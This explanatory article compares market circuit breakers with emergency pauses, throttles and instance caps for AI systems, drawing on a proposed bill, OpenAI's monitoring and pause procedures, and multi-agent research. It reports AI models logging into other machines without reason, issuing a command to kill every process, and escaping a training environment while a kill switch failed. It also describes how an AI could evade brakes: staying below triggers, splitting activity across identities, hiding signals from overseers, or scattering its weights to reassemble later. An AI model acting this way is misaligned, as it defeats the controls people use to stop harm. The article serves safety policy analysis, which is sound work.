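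A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

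The bill sets no time limit on an emergency order and no conditions for restarting the system. It requires the agency to consider, when writing the rules, whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It also lists switching to a backup or an earlier version of the system as an option. For a hospital or power company that relied on the system, this option could matter more than throttling.

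### What companies can already do

Ansari found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all limit how fast customers can send requests. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to track every one of its research jobs in which a model produces output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The output also stops if the system itself fails, which is the kind of default Gruetzemacher recommends.

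*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's safety statement of 18 November 2026, includes this ability. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step, carrying out an order to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company decided whether to pause a job in August. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the job if they couldn't. Under these limits, a model could have kept working for up to an hour after the detection before anyone ordered a pause.

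OpenAI has since proposed to rely less on people responding in time. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that the company's guidelines, published on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline. Any one of the senior leaders who review a training run could also veto it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time.

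OpenAI had already made an emergency stop that summer, after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It immediately paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each paused job. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In mid-August, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI's largest planned training run of that type was on hold.

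OpenAI described all this as slowing the pace of development, but each job was stopped completely and then cautiously restarted. Companies routinely use rate limits, but there seems to be no public example of one containing an emergency by making a model run more slowly or by capping the number of copies.

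## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it break down?

The comparison holds best for accidents in which AI agents trigger one another inside a single company or on a single platform. It is weaker when the agents run at many companies, and weakest when an AI system resists being slowed. Slowing AI could give people a lot more time to respond, but the amount depends on how much of an agent's time goes to running the model and how much to using its tools.

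Market brakes rely on six conditions, which AI meets only in part:

| Condition | Stock exchanges | AI at one company | AI at many companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger people can measure in real time | Yes, the price | Activity, but not harm | No agreed measure |
| A point that all activity passes through | Yes, under common rules | Yes, if the company connects every job | No |
| Something useful to do during a pause | Yes, gather orders | Yes, find and fix the fault | Only if companies share information |
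| An orderly restart | Yes, an auction | Possible, job by job | No agreed procedure |
| Harm that people can undo | Partly, by cancelling trades | Sometimes | Less often |
| Participants who don't work against the brake | Mostly | In accidents | In accidents |

### A trigger that everyone accepts

A share price is public and changes with every trade. A large fall is also a loss to someone, so a price trigger measures something close to the harm itself.

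For AI, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching how fast transactions between agents increase, how much of a shared resource one group of agents holds, and how quickly agents create new tools. A platform could track all of these in real time, but they measure activity rather than harm. When concert tickets go on sale, agents buying them might cause the same jump in transactions as agents passing on a malicious instruction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, recommend hard limits on how often each agent may act or use a tool, but concede that the right limits are difficult to set.

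Some harmful behaviour may leave no visible sign. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, so that even an overseer who reads everything cannot tell that they are coordinating.

OpenAI tries to judge what a model is doing instead of counting its actions. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company estimates that this monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. It is also much slower than reading a price, because up to an hour could pass before anyone ordered a pause.

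### One switch, many providers

OpenAI's Control Room lets the company stop its research jobs from one place. Several organisations that share a platform could agree to a similar control. But Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has the authority to stop every agent on the open internet. Some developers also publish models for anyone to download, and they can't slow copies running on other people's computers.

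Companies could agree to a joint halt, but Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought them together to plan one. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it interrupted a service others relied on.

When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but if it was wrong, OpenAI's pause did nothing to slow Anthropic's models, just as the NYSE's slowdown in 2010 did not slow other exchanges. Competition makes this problem worse because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, safety checks can put an agent at a disadvantage against agents without them by making it slower and more expensive.

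There may still be fewer points to control than agents. If thousands of firms' agents depend on a few companies' models, those companies could slow most of the agents at once. Sharing models also makes a cascade more likely. Wang and Saxena cite a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that institutions using the same models and data may behave alike.

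### What people could do with the time

A market halt gives buyers time to place orders, and their buying can end a fall even if nobody finds out what caused it. AI has no equivalent of these buyers, so an AI pause helps only if somebody uses it to find and fix the problem.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause of this kind. Staff were testing a model trained to work on long tasks, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. In one case, a computing resource it was using disappeared, and it began logging in to other machines without a good reason. OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. During its two-week training pause in August, OpenAI staged attacks on its own research systems to find weaknesses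 and extended its monitoring to more jobs.

AI can therefore meet this condition, but the useful work took much longer than the 15 minutes of a US market halt. In 15 minutes, people might identify a false alarm or disconnect a faulty tool.

### Restarting a task halfway through

A trade has either happened or not, but an AI agent may be in the middle of a task when its operator stops it. For example, an agent stopped after paying an invoice but before recording the payment may pay it again if it restarts from its last saved record.

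Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten applications that use AI agents. The system can rebuild some of what an agent accumulates during a task, such as the model's temporary memory of the conversation. It must preserve changed files and databases, and account for effects elsewhere, such as an email the agent has sent. They recommend saving an agent's progress during quiet moments between steps, but an emergency stop may come during a step.

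Throttling avoids most of this difficulty because the agents keep working. Some tools might time out waiting for a slow model, but the operator would not have to reconstruct thousands of half-finished tasks. In an accident, this may be the best reason to slow AI systems before stopping them.

A market halt usually ends after a set time. But OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) before continuing it. This condition is sensible after a serious incident, but it means nobody can say in advance how long a pause will last.

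### Harm that nobody can cancel

Exchanges could cancel trades after the Flash Crash because they had records of both sides, and the shares and money could be returned. Some of what AI agents do is equally easy to reverse, such as deleting a file that has a backup, but an operator cannot take back leaked data.

For valuable deals between agents, Reid and colleagues recommend a period in which either side can cancel. This would help only if people noticed a mistake before the other party shipped the goods or made further commitments. Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action in a market, which would give people a chance to prevent harm they couldn't undo.

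Slowing the model does little against harm done in a single step. The long-running model that OpenAI tested issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop on the system where it was working, but the command timed out before it could run. A throttle would only have delayed the command slightly.

### Harm that doubles every ten minutes

A throttle is more useful when harm builds up. Suppose harmful actions double every 10 minutes, and people need two hours to respond. The harm grows by

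growth factor = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

A quantity that doubles every 10 minutes doubles 12 times in two hours, growing by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096. If the operator slows everything the agents do by a factor of four, each doubling takes 40 minutes, so the quantity doubles only three times in two hours and grows by a factor of 8.

But throttling a model slows only the model, and agents also spend time running programs, loading websites and waiting for other tools. Suppose each 10-minute cycle has 2 minutes of model time and 8 minutes of tool time. Slowing the model fourfold makes the cycle 16 minutes long (8 + 8), which allows 7.5 doublings in two hours, or growth by a factor of about 181. Reducing that factor to 8 would require slowing the model sixteenfold.

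The share of running time that real agents spend on the model and on tools varies widely. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that tools took between 54% and 73% of running time, depending on the model. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took 71% to 98% on other tasks. In Chang and colleagues' tests, running experiments took 90% of an automated research agent's time. The table applies the fourfold throttle across this range.

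| Model's share of each cycle | Doubling time with the throttle | Growth in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 39 minutes | 8 times |
| 71% | 31 minutes | 14 times |
| 46% | 24 minutes | 33 times |
| 27% | 18 minutes | 99 times |
| 20%, as in the example | 16 minutes | 181 times |
| 10% | 13 minutes | About 600 times |

The throttle prevents most of the growth even in the last row, but an operator who expected a factor of 8 would be badly surprised.

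Two other brakes don't depend on this split. If every action were delayed by 30 minutes, and each round of harm depended on the previous one, the cycle would last 40 minutes and the factor would be 8. Ordinary actions would be delayed too, unless the operator could limit the delay to risky ones. An instance cap could work if the harm was growing because agents were copying themselves. Starting from one, the number of copies would reach a cap of 100 after about 66 minutes and stay there instead of growing to 4,096.

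A full pause stops the harm from growing. Unless people remove the cause during the pause, the harm starts doubling every 10 minutes again as soon as the pause ends.

Both brakes could also slow the response. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Suppose half of the two-hour response is model time, and the fourfold throttle also applies to the responders' model. The response then takes five hours, and the harm grows by a factor of 181 even if the harmful agents slow by the full factor of four. If the whole response were model time, it would take eight hours, and the harm would grow by a factor of 4,096, the same as without a throttle. A throttle therefore has to exempt the systems that people need to end the emergency, and the operator has to keep harmful agents from using that exemption.

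### Who pays when AI slows down?

A general throttle slows the service for people who are not involved in the incident, and it may slow them more than it slows the agents causing it. When the model runs at a quarter of its normal speed, a chatbot answer that usually takes 10 seconds takes 40. The agent in the example spends most of its time on tools, so each cycle takes only 60% longer. Slowing or suspending particular accounts would be fairer, if the operator knew which ones to choose.

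OpenAI also bears some of the cost of its safeguards. It said that stronger security after the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It will not bill customers for the extra computing its monitoring needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

False alarms could make these costs routine. Suppose a monitoring system checks for an emergency every hour and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, or about nine times a year. If real emergencies happen once in ten years, there are about 88 false alarms for each real emergency, and the staff who receive the alarms will learn to assume nothing is wrong.

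A cheaper brake makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm in a real emergency. On average, it is worth using only if the chance that the alarm is real is above 10%. A throttle that costs $2 million and would prevent $60 million of harm is worth using above about 3%. The pause becomes the better choice only above 20%, when its additional protection outweighs its additional cost. An operator might therefore slow a system first and stop it if the evidence gets stronger. With 88 false alarms for each real one, however, the chance is only about 1%, and neither brake would be worth using until the monitoring improved.

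OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause a job after a serious alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. This makes a real emergency harder to dismiss, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive. OpenAI made its first safeguards for the long-running model deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. US exchanges similarly raised their triggers after the halts of October 1997. Each adjustment may be sensible, but enough of them could cause the safeguards to miss a real emergency.

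Gruetzemacher suggests reducing the harm a drastic shutdown would cause, for example by making food, medicine and power supplies less dependent on the systems that would stop working. Officials would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one.

### Accidents among agents

The comparison is most convincing for accidental cascades. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many people use agents to choose a service such as insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it. Demand surges, so the insurer raises its price, and the agents all leave for the next cheapest insurer, which then does the same. Each agent is doing its job, and none has a reason to evade a throttle. The platform can count the switches and has the authority to delay them.

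Reid and colleagues expect compulsory delays to dampen such cycles. But if every agent waits equally long, they may still all move together, only more slowly. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, slowing all the agents equally did not prevent a crash after fake news, while giving them different speeds often did. Whether the delay varies between agents may therefore matter as much as its length.

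Gruetzemacher argues that people can stop an accident without understanding it, by breaking the connection between the systems. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can be safe individually but dangerous in combination, which is a reason to have a brake on the whole system. A developer who tests each agent alone would miss that danger.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single very capable system, because regulators can set rules for visible transactions without understanding what happens inside a model. Hidden coordination would weaken this argument, but accidental cascades don't involve concealment. The main weakness is that researchers have tested such brakes on AI agents only in simulations.

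### A system that expects the brake

Traders also anticipate circuit breakers, and some sell early when a halt seems near. But they generally want the exchange to survive, and regulators can identify and punish them. An AI system that resisted human control might have no such reasons to hold back.

An AI system could do harm while staying below the trigger. If a brake takes effect only when harmful actions double within an hour, a system that increases them by 50% an hour never triggers it, yet after a day they are about 17,000 times as frequent. Price bands likewise fail to stop slow falls. A limit on an agent's total activity, which Reid and colleagues also recommend, would partly address this, but a system with many identities could divide its activity among them to keep each one under the limit. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people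 behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Both they and Tomašev and colleagues recommend secrecy about the brake. Secrecy would make evasion harder, but a system could learn about the trigger by watching when the brake took effect.

An AI system could also wait for the brake to end. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among many people's home devices. It leaves behind a small program that reads the news and reassembles the system once the authorities start to lift their restrictions. An orderly restart would then trigger the system's return. No known system has done this, and it would require access to a great many devices.

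Reid and colleagues point out that a test can show that a system has an ability, but can't show that it lacks one if the system has a reason to hide it. Controls can also fail when people need them. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

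A brake can still work on someone who expects it. A trader who expects a halt can sell beforehand but can't trade on that exchange during it. Similarly, an AI system that expects to be throttled will still slow down if it runs entirely on machines the operator controls. The comparison breaks down once the system can disable the throttle or run elsewhere.
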